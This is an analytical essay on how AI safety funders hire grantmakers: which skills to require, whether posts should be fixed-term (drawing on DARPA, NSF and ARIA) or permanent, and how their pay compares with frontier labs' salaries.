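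Good judgment about people is the skill that matters most here, and years at a foundation are only one sign of it. 80,000 Hours treats it as separate from subject expertise and looks for other evidence, such as a history of hiring people who did very well or of introducing people who then worked well together. The head of a research team might have that history without ever having made a grant. Being an excellent researcher doesn't guarantee good judgment about people. Mendel says that applicants who are strong researchers occasionally have disqualifying qualities, even when they look very good on paper. Hazell adds that temperament matters, because someone who wants to spend six months on a single research question will probably dislike a job that covers many subjects thinly.

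### What funders ask for

Funders disagree about how much to require of one person. OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* advertises for the founding grantmaker of a programme on testing models and making them safer. Schmidt Sciences' *Senior Program Scientist, AI and Advanced Computing Institute* describes a more senior job covering the funder's whole AI portfolio. Longview's *AI Grantmaker (Generalist or US AI Policy)* (2025) covers two posts, and the generalist one is the closer comparison.

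| Post | Technical background | Contacts | Funding experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, technical grantmakers | From about six months to five or more years in technical AI safety, depending on level; published safety research useful but not required | Building relationships is part of the job, but existing ones are not on the list | Not on the list |
| OpenAI Foundation, programme officer | At least three years in AI safety, ideally with hands-on research | A bonus | A bonus |
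| Schmidt Sciences, senior programme scientist | Advanced degree focused on AI, ten or more years in AI, and hands-on work with advanced models | "Deep relationships in the AI community" required | Designing funding programmes preferred |
| Longview, generalist | Some knowledge of how companies build and deploy frontier systems | Knowledge of the key people and organisations | One accepted background among several, even if unrelated to AI |

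None of them requires funding experience, even though the person Schmidt Sciences hires will help three to five programme and visiting scientists improve their grantmaking. Schmidt Sciences comes closest to requiring every ability, but it wants expertise in AI generally. Interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, appears only among its preferred specialities, and the new hire will also advise on AI and the humanities. A candidate could meet its requirements after a distinguished career in machine learning without having thought much about alignment, while many good alignment researchers would not have the ten years' experience it asks for. This may suit a general science funder, but it would be a poor template for an alignment programme.

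Longview's generalist post would accept someone who had only evaluated grants unrelated to AI. This makes more sense for a funder with a broad portfolio and specialists on staff. A year later, Longview's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026) advertised for one to three people who would each be responsible for a significant share of Longview's US policy grants.

Coefficient Giving allows candidates to substitute other professional work for some safety experience. An associate programme officer typically has two to four years in technical AI safety, or six months to two years plus at least three years in another profession. For a senior programme officer, the alternatives are five years in safety, or two years plus at least six elsewhere. A year in safety therefore counts for very roughly two years of other work, but Coefficient requires some safety experience at every level. Responsibilities increase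 with experience. Associate programme officers may be asked to create new grant opportunities and look after the largest grantees, and senior programme officers may manage other grantmakers and a large share of the budget.

Readers can easily misunderstand such lists. Hazell suggested that the senior people in short supply had perhaps six or more years of work experience. A commenter on Muehlhauser's post took this as a requirement and objected that the advertisement should have mentioned it, since thousands of people might otherwise apply in vain. Hazell and Muehlhauser both replied that many grantmakers don't need to be senior. In its technical advertisement, Coefficient lists seven desirable qualities, describes only published research as "not a hard requirement", and encourages anyone in doubt to apply. A funder could save applicants a lot of effort by stating which qualities a new hire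 needs on the first day and which it will teach during the first year.

### How quickly the requirements use up the field

Some invented percentages show how much each requirement can cost. Take the sceptic's estimate of 1,400 people working full-time on AI safety, and suppose that 20% have the technical judgment, which leaves 280. If 25% of those have the network, 70 remain. If 10% of those have funding experience, seven remain, and if 10% of the seven would change jobs, the funder can expect to find 0.7 of a person. Dropping one requirement and keeping the other percentages the same gives these results:

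| Requirement dropped | Candidates willing to move |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 |
| Network | 2.8 |
| Technical judgment | 3.5 |
| Funding experience | 7 |

A funder enlarges the pool of candidates most by dropping the requirement that the fewest people meet. Here that is funding experience, which is also the easiest of the three requirements to teach. If technical judgment had been the rarest, dropping it would have added candidates who couldn't do the job.

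The calculation underestimates the number of candidates if the percentages describe the field as a whole, because the abilities tend to go together. People with good technical judgment often got it by working with other researchers, so more than 25% of them will have a network, and funders are more likely to have asked well-connected people to evaluate grants. If half of those with the judgment also have the network, and a fifth of the people with both have funding experience, the funder finds 2.8 willing candidates with all three abilities, or 14 if it doesn't require funding experience.

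Willingness to move probably works in the opposite direction, because the people who know the field best are usually settled in their jobs. If only 5% of the best-qualified people would move, the two totals fall to 1.4 and seven. Asking for funding experience still removes four-fifths of the candidates, and that ratio matters more than the exact numbers. Doubling the share who would move, through better pay or a more attractive post, would help as much as doubling the number who qualify.

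Requiring experience in AI safety funding specifically narrows the search even further, to roughly the 30 to 60 full-time equivalents in Hazell's estimate, plus people who have left such jobs. A funder that hires one of them from another funder may gain a very good programme manager, but this doesn't increase the number in the field.

### Hiring grantmakers from other fields

A funder could instead hire experienced grantmakers from other fields and pay technical advisers to assess the science. A commenter on *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven* argues that many core skills would carry over, including evaluating proposals, making decisions with uncertain information and managing a portfolio. The commenter thinks these grantmakers mainly lack context, which they could acquire faster than a funder could train grantmakers from scratch. 80,000 Hours also says that a grantmaker from a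 major foundation may be a strong candidate without a formal background in AI safety, as long as they learn the basics.

This arrangement could also draw on the knowledge of researchers who won't take a full-time job. The commenter who criticised Coefficient's technical understanding sent it a list of about ten potential grantmakers. Many of them didn't want to leave research or other roles entirely, but were interested in regranting, where a funder gives an outside person a budget to grant at their own discretion. Some might be equally happy to advise for a few hours a week.

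Evidence from biosecurity gives some support for hiring people from outside the subject. In its May 2026 advertisement, Coefficient Giving said that many of its most effective biosecurity grantmakers come from non-biology backgrounds. That team often helps to launch new organisations, which suggests that active grantmaking doesn't always need a specialist. In the same advertisement, however, Coefficient Giving calls technical expertise a significant asset for work where AI and biology meet, and it doesn't say that the successful outsiders came from other foundations. It may also be easier for an outsider to tell whether protective equipment works than whether a theory of alignment is sound.

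One reply to the Inkhaven commenter's proposal was that knowledge of the field matters more for active grantmaking. The Theorem grant illustrates this. A technical adviser would have received a $10,000 request and might well have called it reasonable. The larger plan came out of conversations between the applicant and a grantmaker who understood the subject, before there was a larger application for an adviser to read.

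Advisers have other drawbacks. When two of them disagree, the generalist still has to decide between them. In a small field, many will also be collaborators or rivals of the applicants, and a commenter on Muehlhauser's post suspected that truly independent AI specialists might be hard to find.

Each side is right about some grants. An experienced grantmaker with advisers could handle most renewals of established organisations, where the main questions are about management, budgets and whether the grantee did what it promised. They could also handle most grants for training programmes and conferences, and narrow requests for proposals if a specialist writes the request and outside reviewers score the applications. This arrangement works much less well for an unfamiliar research agenda, a researcher with an unusual idea and no track record, or a new organisation whose purpose the funder has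 to help define. Those grants need a programme manager who can argue about the research with the applicant.

Kim would instead have some people work out what the field needs and turn it into detailed project plans, so that funders would only have to judge whether an applicant could carry out a given plan. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, already does something like this through its Launch Sequence. It pays $10,000 for each proposal it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to run the project, and helps look for someone to lead it. Atlas Computing wants to employ people full-time to find and scope neglected problems. Dividing the work like this could let busy researchers contribute ideas without changing jobs.

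But Kim gives no results from either scheme, and acknowledges that people who can see what the field lacks are hard to find and rarely willing to leave their current roles. A funder can plan a testing tool or a training course in detail and then look for someone to build it, but plans for exploratory research change as results come in, and the person who had the idea is often best placed to pursue it.

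A larger funder can spread the abilities across a team without relying on outsiders for the technical part. In *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, Coefficient Giving wants the team to collectively cover technical fluency, finding and developing founders, and building political coalitions, and asks each grantmaker for depth in at least one. An alignment programme could do the same with one person who knows the theory, another who knows experimental work on current models, and a third who has run grants elsewhere.

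A funder making its first hire doesn't have that choice. It would do better to appoint someone with strong technical judgment and a reasonable number of contacts, and pay an experienced grantmaker from another field to advise them for the first year. The adviser can review budgets, draft grant conditions and sit in on difficult conversations without knowing the research field. This reverses the usual proposal and leaves decisions about the research with the person who understands it.

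## Choosing between a fixed term and a permanent post

People who understand the research usually have research jobs already, and may be willing to leave them for a few years but not permanently. Several government science agencies therefore hire them for a fixed term or borrow them from universities. In late 2025, Coefficient Giving instead advertised the posts on its technical AI safety team as full-time and permanent.

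### How the agencies hire

The best-known term limits are at DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research. Its programme managers propose an idea, build a programme around it and leave within a few years. In the Computing Research Association's *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021), a former manager recalls that every manager's badge carried an expiry date. The United States later set up similar agencies for energy (ARPA-E) and health (ARPA-H), and Britain set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

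The agencies describe the end date to applicants in different ways. DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* presents it as a motivation, since each passing day leaves less time to make an impact. ARPA-H (2026) says that it keeps perspectives fresh. ARPA-E's *Program Director* mainly reassures applicants that the contacts they make there will help their later careers. ARIA will discuss an 80% commitment with exceptional candidates, which might suit a researcher who wants to keep a small project going.

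The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds US research in every field outside medicine, borrows academics and calls them rotators. Under NSF's *Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) Assignment Opportunities*, a rotator works at NSF but remains employed by their university, and NSF contributes an agreed amount towards their salary and benefits. About a third of NSF's programme directors are rotators, according to Hoenen and Kolympiris in *The value of insiders as mentors*.

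| Employer | First contract | Renewal | Return to the old job |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | Two years | Possible, up to four years in total | None advertised |
| ARPA-E | Usually three to five years | Possible | None advertised, but universities, national laboratories and nonprofits can lend staff for up to four years |
| ARPA-H | Three years | Up to three more years | None advertised |
| ARIA | Three years | Possible, for two more years | None advertised |
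| NSF rotators | Up to two years, with one year agreed at first | Up to two more years | Yes, because the person never leaves the university's employment |
| Coefficient Giving, technical posts | Permanent | Not needed | None advertised |

These limits are less rigid than they look. DARPA's maximum was six years in 2021, and its *Program Managers* now gives the typical stay as less than five. DARPA has also taken people on loan, and in 2016 it listed a manager on his second tour, 14 years after he started his first. The National Academies describe a renewable three-year term at ARPA-E, but the agency's own advertisement gives a range. NSF is stricter about returning. An NSF page from 2008 said that loans were legally limited to four years and that rotators should not expect another NSF job for at least a year afterwards.

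### Reasons for an end date

Kathleen Fisher, who runs ARIA and used to manage programmes at DARPA, says in ARIA's *Term-limited by design* that a time limit makes people bolder and forces them to decide. ARIA adds that its directors have to cut projects that aren't working and put more into those that are. This testimony comes from people who thrived in such jobs and are now recruiting for them. Many alignment programme managers already have a reason to hurry because they expect very powerful AI within a few years, so a contract end date probably adds little urgency. It could even do harm by favouring projects that produce something before the manager leaves, at the expense of slower mathematical work.

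Regularly bringing in new people matters more in alignment than in most sciences, because someone who stopped doing experiments three years ago learned on models that nobody uses any more. But a research plan can go out of date in a year, so even managers on three-year terms need a way to keep up while they are in the job. NSF's *Rotator Program* lets people continue their own research under an approved plan, which can cover time, travel and other costs. A private funder could offer the same to permanent staff.

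The most persuasive argument for fixed terms is that they attract people who would take the job for a few years but not for a career. Suraj Bramhavar, who directs ARIA's programme on computing hardware, was running a company based on his own government-funded research when he became interested in the job. He says ARIA gave him more creative freedom and put him in a good position to find future research ideas.

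Still, a permanent contract doesn't oblige anyone to stay. Hazell, for example, left Coefficient after two and a half years. A hesitant researcher risks losing the job they already have, and an end date doesn't protect it. A three-year post without a right of return is in one respect worse than a permanent one, because the researcher gives up the old job and then has to find another by a known date. The main attraction of NSF's arrangement is that the professor is on loan from a university. The end date helps mostly because the university knows when the professor will return.

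The contract's length may hardly matter to researchers who expect AI to transform their field within three years. They will compare the job with what they could do in those years in their own research or at a frontier lab.

Fixed terms also make it easy to remove people, as NSF showed in May 2025. Its *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025) set out a cut in temporary staff from 368 to about 70, mostly by not renewing appointments. NSF was also cutting its permanent executive posts from 143 to 59, but for those it had to run a formal process and find other positions for many of the people affected.

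The people who left NSF were not necessarily the weakest. Micah Cheatham, its chief management officer, said the agency looked at whose skills would support the administration's priorities (Zhang, 2026, *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates*). By the time Eos published *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations*, he was calling the remaining staff of about 1,300 "too low". A donor who has lost interest in a subject could likewise end a programme without deciding that its manager had done badly.

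Being able to remove staff easily at the end of a term matters less to a private funder in the United States, where employers can usually dismiss people without waiting for a contract to expire. An end date might still help the funder part with a programme manager who is only adequate, but whom colleagues like and nobody would dismiss. But the end date also applies to the best programme managers, unless the funder is willing to renew some contracts and not others.

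### David Dalrymple at ARIA

In AI safety, for example, ARIA appointed David Dalrymple, an alignment researcher usually known as davidad, to direct a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme aims to provide mathematical guarantees that code, control systems and models produced with AI are correct and fail safely. Dalrymple's original plan had three parts: a set of mathematical tools, a team to develop AI systems that could use them, and trials in physical settings such as energy grids.

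Dalrymple dropped the second part in November 2025. He explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected over the previous year, so many of the abilities he had planned to fund would probably arrive anyway. The competition to choose a team was close to its deadline, and he told two colleagues that he would probably select nobody. He hadn't thought of cancelling it until ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

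ARIA later cancelled the next funding call for physical applications too and moved that part of the programme towards cybersecurity. First-phase projects already under way could run to their planned end.

Dalrymple handed the programme to Nora Ammann after almost three years, close to a standard first term. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes the move as his decision, and he stayed on as technical adviser. Ammann had worked on the programme since before it began and had effectively been running it with him. The teams building the tools kept their contracts, funding and objectives. ARIA published a revised plan in May 2026 and has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure.

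The handover seems to have gone smoothly because so much stayed the same, although ARIA uses it to argue that progress doesn't depend on continuity. The successor already knew the research teams, the founder was still available for advice, and the main contracts didn't change. A funder that brought in a stranger on the day the old manager left couldn't expect the same result.

The case shows that a term-limited director can abandon part of his own plan, and that his programme can survive his departure. It does not show that the end date produced the boldest decision, the change of plan. Dalrymple attributes that change to the speed of AI progress, and a colleague's question made him see that he could act on it at once. ARIA could also have extended his appointment, so the term limit may not be why he left. It is too early to know whether the cybersecurity projects will succeed.

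### What turnover costs

A funder loses working time whenever it changes programme manager. Suppose a new manager needs six months to learn the job and the post stands empty for six months between holders. With three-year terms, each cycle lasts three and a half years, and the manager works at full output for two and a half of them, or 71% of the time. If each holder stays for six years, the figure is 85%.

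A six-month vacancy is realistic. In its late 2025 round, Coefficient set an application deadline in November and hoped to make offers in February. Writing the advertisement adds time before the deadline, and the successful candidate may have to give notice after accepting.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Three-year stay | Six-year stay |
|---|---|---|
| Six months to learn, six months vacant | 71% | 85% |
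| Six months to learn, no vacancy | 83% | 92% |
| Six months to learn, six months vacant, final six months lost to winding down | 57% | 77% |

A fixed end date lets the funder look for a successor in advance, while a permanent employee may give only a few weeks' notice. The fairest comparison may therefore be between a three-year term with no vacancy, at 83%, and a six-year stay followed by a vacancy, at 85%. On these assumptions, a permanent employee would have to stay five and a half years to match a succession of three-year terms.

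Many permanent staff do not stay long. All three of Coefficient's technical grantmakers left in 2021. If the person in a permanent post leaves every two and a half years and the post then stays vacant for six months, the funder gets full output only 67% of the time. A funder should check how long its permanent staff stay before rejecting a fixed term as too short.

Fixed terms also mean more hiring. According to a DARPA programme manager in *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies*, the agency has to replace about a fifth of its programme managers each year, so it must recruit aggressively without lowering its technical standards. With three-year terms and no extensions, a funder would have to replace a third of its programme managers each year. Coefficient's technical team of five or six would then lose about two people a year, and might have to repeat its last hiring round every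 year to stay the same size.

A rigid term limit looks worse if very powerful AI may arrive soon. A funder might think the next four years matter far more than later ones. A manager who stays for all four would give it three and a half years at full output, after six months of training. If the manager leaves after three years, the funder gets only two and a half, because the post is empty for the first half of the fourth year and a newcomer is in training for the second. The loss falls in the year when the funder may most need an experienced person. An option to extend the term by one year would avoid it.

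When a programme manager leaves, the funder also loses knowledge that isn't in the files, such as why a colleague distrusted a particular referee or what a grantee promised over the phone. NSF can have many rotators because it has permanent staff to teach them. According to an article for professors from the American Institute of Physics, rotators may find the agency's rules unfamiliar and their sudden responsibility intimidating, but permanent staff train and support them. A funder with a single programme manager has nobody to train a successor when that person leaves.

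Some grants will still be running when the programme manager who made them leaves. If a manager spends six months learning and then makes two-year grants at a steady rate, only a fifth of those grants will finish within a three-year term, compared with nearly two-thirds within a six-year term. The shorter term gives the manager much less chance to learn from mistakes, and the successor has to decide whether to renew work that somebody else believed in. DARPA's programmes last only three to five years, and it handles the problem partly through what *The DARPA Model for Transformative Technologies* calls "multigenerational programs", in which promising results from one programme lead to another. This works only if the institution still wants to pursue the subject under a new manager.

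### When the next employer is a grantee

A manager on a fixed term will be looking for work as the term ends, and in alignment many of the likely employers are grantees, future applicants or frontier labs. Even an honest manager might ask fewer hard questions about a renewal for an organisation they hope to join, or hesitate to fund researchers who embarrass a lab. Permanent staff face the same temptation when they think about leaving, but everyone on a fixed term faces it in the final year.

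NSF's conflict-of-interest rules bar rotators from evaluating proposals from previous collaborators. While at NSF, rotators can apply for its money only to continue or extend work it already funds. They may lead a new application the day after they leave, but for a year somebody else has to negotiate with NSF on their behalf.

A private funder could easily copy the last rule and have a former programme manager who joins a grantee stay out of talks with the old funder for a year. A complete ban on working for recent grantees would be safer in theory, but in such a small field it would rule out many of the jobs a good candidate might want next, and some would turn the post down as a result. It seems better to require managers to disclose any job discussion with a grantee as soon as it begins and to pass that organisation's grants to someone else. A funder with only one person who can judge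 the research will have to pay an outside reviewer for those decisions.

When a university lends a researcher, the funder knows the researcher's next employer from the start and can keep them away from that university's applications. A loan from a frontier lab is harder to manage. The lab has an interest in grants to organisations that test its models, in research that might lead to regulation, and in work that helps its competitors, and the researcher may own its shares. Excluding the researcher from every grant that could affect the lab might keep them out of much of the portfolio. Such a loan would work best in a narrow area with few commercial consequences, perhaps the mathematical theory of alignment.

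### What rotators take home

The best numbers on temporary grantmakers concern what happens after they go home. Hoenen and Kolympiris identified academics who returned to their universities from NSF between 2009 and 2011, then followed new assistant professors in the same departments. They had 210 of these newcomers in 64 departments, and compared them with three other groups:

- 25 who joined a rotator's department but did not overlap with the rotator after the return from NSF
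- 104 who had the same doctoral supervisors as the newcomers but took jobs in departments without a rotator
- 60 who joined similar departments at the rotators' universities

Compared with the first group, the newcomers raised about $113,000 more from NSF in the first year after the rotator came back and $92,000 more in the second, a total of nearly half the average first NSF grant. The effect then faded. The estimated effect was smaller in the comparison with people who had shared a supervisor, which better accounts for differences in the researchers' ability and training. The newcomers became more likely to win small and medium grants, but not large ones.

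*Learning by Seconding*, by Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, reports that colleagues who had previously raised little money gained about $138,000 over five years, while established colleagues gained less.

Hoenen and Kolympiris attribute the newcomers' gains to mentoring by rotators, who had learned what NSF wanted, how to present an idea and where to send it. The comparisons make it unlikely that the whole effect comes from rotators working in better departments, although nobody assigned the newcomers to departments at random. But the study measures money won, which is a poor guide to whether the science improved. NSF's budget doesn't grow when applicants write better proposals, so much of the gain probably came at the expense of other researchers. The study also doesn't compare the grants that rotators chose with those chosen by permanent staff, so a funder can't use it to determine which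 kind of employee has better judgment.

An alignment funder might benefit more than NSF did if it has money left over because it receives too few good proposals. A former programme manager could show a university group how to turn a vague interest in alignment into a project worth funding. But they could also teach the group to imitate what the funder already likes, and the shift towards smaller grants suggests that rotators' advice tends to be cautious. The funder can limit the unfairness by publishing the same advice for everyone. It can also use the finding when negotiating with a head of department who is reluctant to release a researcher, since the department's junior staff may gain when that person returns.

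### Between a fixed term and a permanent post

A renewable term keeps most of the advantages of an end date without forcing out a good manager. ARPA-H's three-year term, renewable for up to three more, would be a reasonable model. The funder needs to decide on renewal about a year before the contract ends, which leaves roughly six months to find a successor and six for the two to work together. If it waits until the last few months, the manager will start looking elsewhere, and the funder may lose someone it wanted to keep.

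A funder can avoid a gap between programme managers by starting each successor six months before the previous three-year term ends, so that somebody is always working at full output. This means paying three years of salary for every two and a half years, which adds 20% to the salary bill. That is a small cost compared with a portfolio of tens of millions of dollars a year. ARIA went further by having Ammann work beside Dalrymple from the beginning. A funder can do the same by hiring a deputy who could take over, but it then has to keep the deputy interested until the post becomes free.

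Loans suit jobs that people can learn quickly. Someone who comes for one year and needs six months to learn the whole job spends half the loan learning it. The same person could start almost at once on a single request for proposals in their own specialty, with a permanent colleague to handle budgets, contracts and difficult grantees. Loaned staff are also likely to be expensive. According to EPTA's *National Science Foundation*, a summary of a study of the agency's staffing, rotators (staff on loan) made up about 12% of NSF's workforce between 2008 and 2017 but 17% of its staff costs. Part of the difference is due to senior scientists earning more than clerical staff.

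A larger team can mix the two. With NSF's proportion of about one rotator in three, a team of six would have two borrowed researchers and four permanent staff. The team's manager should be one of the permanent staff. By October 2024, rotators filled six of NSF's eight top directorate posts and half of its 36 division directorships. NSF then had to reorganise because federal guidance doesn't allow people on loan to supervise federal employees. That rule doesn't bind a private funder, but a team whose leaders all leave every few years will still have trouble keeping its methods and institutional knowledge.

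A funder with only one programme manager can't mix fixed-term and permanent contracts. It could offer a researcher a permanent post and help them ask their current employer for a year or two of unpaid leave. The researcher could then try the work without giving up their old job, and the funder wouldn't have to replace a good manager who wanted to stay.

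## Setting pay against frontier labs

A researcher who leaves a frontier lab to work for a funder usually takes a pay cut, whether the new contract is fixed-term or permanent. The size of the cut depends on which lab they leave, how senior they are and what happens to the lab's shares.

### What funders pay

Coefficient Giving advertises starting pay by level. The table compares the ranges it offered technical grantmakers in late 2025 with those it offered in May 2026 for roles on its other catastrophic-risk teams.

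| Level | Technical team, late 2025 (rounded) | Other teams, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior programme associate | $126,000 to $171,000 | $151,800 to $189,000 |
| Associate programme officer | $172,000 to $234,000 | $204,500 to $254,000 |
| Programme officer | Not advertised | $225,000 to $280,000 |
| Senior programme officer | $212,000 to $287,000 | $257,000 to $319,500 |

Technical staff with strong AI research backgrounds who work in the San Francisco Bay Area can expect the top of the range, which is 35% above the bottom at every level. Coefficient said it could pay exceptional candidates "materially higher" amounts, and urged anyone worried about money to apply and discuss it. These figures include a retirement contribution, so a senior programme officer on $287,000 gets about $264,000 in ordinary salary.

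The bottom of each pay range rose by roughly a fifth and the top by a tenth in about six months, although most of the May posts needed no technical expertise. Coefficient may well have raised its technical pay since.

The heads of large foundations can earn far more. The Bezos Family Foundation gives away about $150 million a year, roughly what Coefficient's technical team gave in 2025, and has advertised for a president at $500,000 to $700,000.

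### What labs and independent groups pay

In early 2026, Anthropic advertised the job of *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* at $350,000 to $500,000 a year, plus shares. It had previously advertised the same job at $315,000 to $340,000, so the top of the range had risen by almost half.

OpenAI's ranges vary more. Its *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* role, which studies whether people can catch misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, pays $250,000 to $445,000. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026) lists the same range for base pay alone, and adds shares and sometimes a performance bonus. *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* starts at $380,000 and requires no earlier work on safety or alignment, so a newcomer to the field could earn a third more than the top of Coefficient's technical scale, before counting shares.

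Google DeepMind's salaries are closer to a funder's. Its *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* role pays up to $253,000 with a target bonus of 15%, or about $291,000 in cash. More senior roles, such as *Senior Staff Research Scientist, Gemini Safety Post-Training, DeepMind* (2026), pay more.

Some nonprofits pay nearly as much in salary as the labs. METR's *Careers* page advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems, offers up to $500,000 in its *Research Scientist/Research Engineer* listing.

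| Employer and post | Advertised salary | Extras |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment researcher | $350,000 to $500,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI, alignment researcher | $250,000 to $445,000 | Shares |
| OpenAI, agent safety researcher | $380,000 to $500,000 | Shares |
| Google DeepMind, safety and alignment engineer | $174,000 to $253,000 | 15% target bonus, shares |
| Google DeepMind, senior staff safety scientist | $262,000 to $365,000 | 25% target bonus, shares |
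| METR, research staff | $250,000 to $450,000, or much more for exceptional researchers | Benefits |
| Transluce, research scientist or engineer | $250,000 to $500,000 | Benefits |

Someone who can judge alignment research well enough to run a portfolio can often get a research post, so a funder has to compete with research salaries. A funder that compared its pay only with jobs of the same title might think it already paid well, because OpenAI has advertised for a research programme manager in alignment at $162,000 to $240,000 plus shares. *On Meeting the Legitimate Needs of Mid-Career Talent* gives the example of a neurosurgeon who is offered $200,000, by far the project's highest salary, but would have to give up a job worth more than $1 million to accept.

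### Four years at a lab and at a funder

A hypothetical alignment researcher with five years' experience who lives in the Bay Area might start at Coefficient as a senior programme officer on $287,000. Her assumed offer from Anthropic is a salary of $400,000 plus shares worth $600,000 when she joins, a quarter of which vest at the end of each year.

The value of the shares is the least certain of these figures, because labs don't advertise it. Under these assumptions, she earns $550,000 a year if the share price stays flat. A commenter on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) gave a similar figure for Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers. Nobody in the discussion confirmed it, and it dates from a year before the company's listing.

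| Job | Salary over four years | Shares after four years | Total | Lead over the funder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | $1.15 million | None | $1.15 million | |
| Lab, share price halves | $1.6 million | $0.3 million | $1.9 million | $0.75 million |
| Lab, share price flat | $1.6 million | $0.6 million | $2.2 million | $1.05 million |
| Lab, share price doubles | $1.6 million | $1.2 million | $2.8 million | $1.65 million |

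The table's figures exclude tax, pay rises, bonuses and further share grants, and assume she sells no shares until the end. Salary accounts for $450,000 of the lab's lead whatever happens to the share price, so even a researcher who thinks AI companies are wildly overvalued would earn less by moving to a funder. For the engineer at Google DeepMind on $253,000 plus the full bonus, cash pay is about equal and shares account for nearly all of the difference.

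A funder could match the $400,000 salary for an extra $113,000 per person a year. For a technical team of six, that comes to about $680,000, less than half of 1% of a $150 million portfolio. Matching the whole package, assuming the lab's share price stays flat, would add about $1.6 million a year, or 1% of the portfolio. A funder can't sensibly match the chance that the shares double. It could tie pay to a lab's share price, but its grantmakers would then gain financially whenever that price rose.

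Some researchers would take the lab job and give the extra money away. An Anthropic employee said in the comments on Carlsmith's post that the company matched early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares, and later employees' one to one, on up to a quarter. If the hypothetical researcher donated all $1.05 million of her extra lab pay and got the less generous match on $150,000 of it, charities would receive $1.2 million over four years. If she became a grantmaker instead, and her judgment improved the use of $47 million a year (the 2025 average for Coefficient's technical investigators) by 1%, that would be worth $1.9 million over the same period. The comparison leaves out what her research at the lab would achieve, which may matter more than either sum.

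### What holds funders' pay down

American charity law probably isn't the main obstacle to higher pay. It limits insiders' pay to reasonable compensation, which is roughly what similar organisations, including businesses, would pay for similar work. A board with no personal interest in the decision should collect salary data and record its reasons. Charities also owe a 21% federal tax on pay above $1 million a year. These rules don't seem to prohibit paying a scarce technical specialist $400,000, particularly when nonprofit research groups advertise salaries of $450,000 and above.

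Coefficient Giving typically employs its US programme staff through a company that is not a tax-exempt charity, so the charity rules may apply less directly to their pay. This arrangement also makes recruits with student loans unlikely to qualify for the federal programme that forgives the loans of people in public service.

Fairness among staff is harder to deal with. A funder that raised only its technical grantmakers' pay to $400,000 would pay them $80,000 more than the top of Coefficient's published scale for senior programme officers on other teams, some of whom run whole programmes. Generalists might reasonably ask why colleagues who investigate similar grants and have similar responsibility should earn so much more. The funder's best answer is that technical grantmakers have better-paid alternatives, which is true but won't satisfy everyone.

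Donors may also see high salaries as waste, and US charities have to publish the salaries of their best-paid people. But donors who want to give quickly without a huge staff might accept a few expensive specialists more readily than a large team of cheaper people. A funder should ask its donors before assuming they would object.

Coefficient reports a staff shortage, which a business would normally address by raising pay until it filled its vacancies. For a funder, this works only if suitable candidates are turning down jobs because of money. Otherwise, it pays more to people who would have come anyway.

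### Ways to pay more

Raising the published range is the simplest remedy. A promise to pay exceptional candidates more does little to attract people who see a maximum of $287,000 and never apply, or who don't think of themselves as exceptional. The funder will probably have to raise existing staff's pay as well, or new recruits will earn more than the colleagues who train them.

A technical supplement costs less because it goes to fewer people. Coefficient already pays one, but it seems to be small. In the May hiring round, when pay depended on team and location, the top of each range was about 24% above the bottom, compared with 35% for the technical posts. If location made the same difference in both rounds, a strong technical background was worth roughly 9%, or perhaps a little more. For a senior programme officer, that is about $23,000 a year, while the salary gap with the lab in the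 example is $113,000.

Bonuses are common in companies but awkward in grantmaking. A bonus based on how much money staff grant gives them a reason to approve weak proposals, and one based on research results would take years to pay out. A bonus for a specific task, such as launching a request for proposals on time, avoids both problems but is unlikely to persuade anyone to leave a lab.

A retention payment makes more sense for a funder whose staff keep leaving. The funder might promise $100,000 to anyone who stays three years, which costs about $33,000 per person per year. The funder can lose about a year of full output each time someone leaves, so the payment is good value if it prevents even a few departures. It won't keep someone who is bored with grantmaking, and the funder probably shouldn't try to keep them.

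Researchers who leave a lab also take a one-off loss, because they normally forfeit their unvested shares. Halfway through the four-year grant in the example, those shares are worth $300,000 at the original price. A funder could replace part of this with a signing payment, some of which the recruit would repay if they left early. It can also let the recruit start just after the next batch of shares vests, and the only downside for the funder is the delay.

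A technical grantmaker on $400,000 without shares would still earn less than many researchers at Anthropic or OpenAI, so anyone mainly interested in money would go there. This weakens the common objection that high pay attracts people who care more about money than about the work. The risk is greater for generalists, who may have no comparable offer, and higher pay would probably bring a funder more weak applications to read.

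Low pay also favours people who have savings, have no children or are already committed to the cause, so a funder may miss good researchers who share its concerns but have a mortgage. Carlsmith similarly wrote that if labs paid safety staff much less than other staff, they would put off people who are somewhat interested in safety but also care about money. He thought this might describe many strong AI researchers.

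### Whether money is what keeps researchers away

Mendel's team found when hiring that people were reluctant to leave research, and a higher salary does not change that. But it may persuade someone who is undecided, or let a parent afford to take a job they want.

Labs can offer the same people both money and research. Anthropic (2026) opened a residency of six weeks to six months for professors, technical founders and senior engineers, which pays the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It argued that as models improve, the ability to frame an agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most in AI research. This ability is close to the research taste funders want. Residents need no background in machine learning, and Anthropic hopes they will go on to full-time AI research.

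Funders looking outside technical research face similar competition. Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* role pays $100,000 to $167,000 for four months and is open to philosophers, economists, lawyers and policy experts, some of whom could have made good grantmakers.

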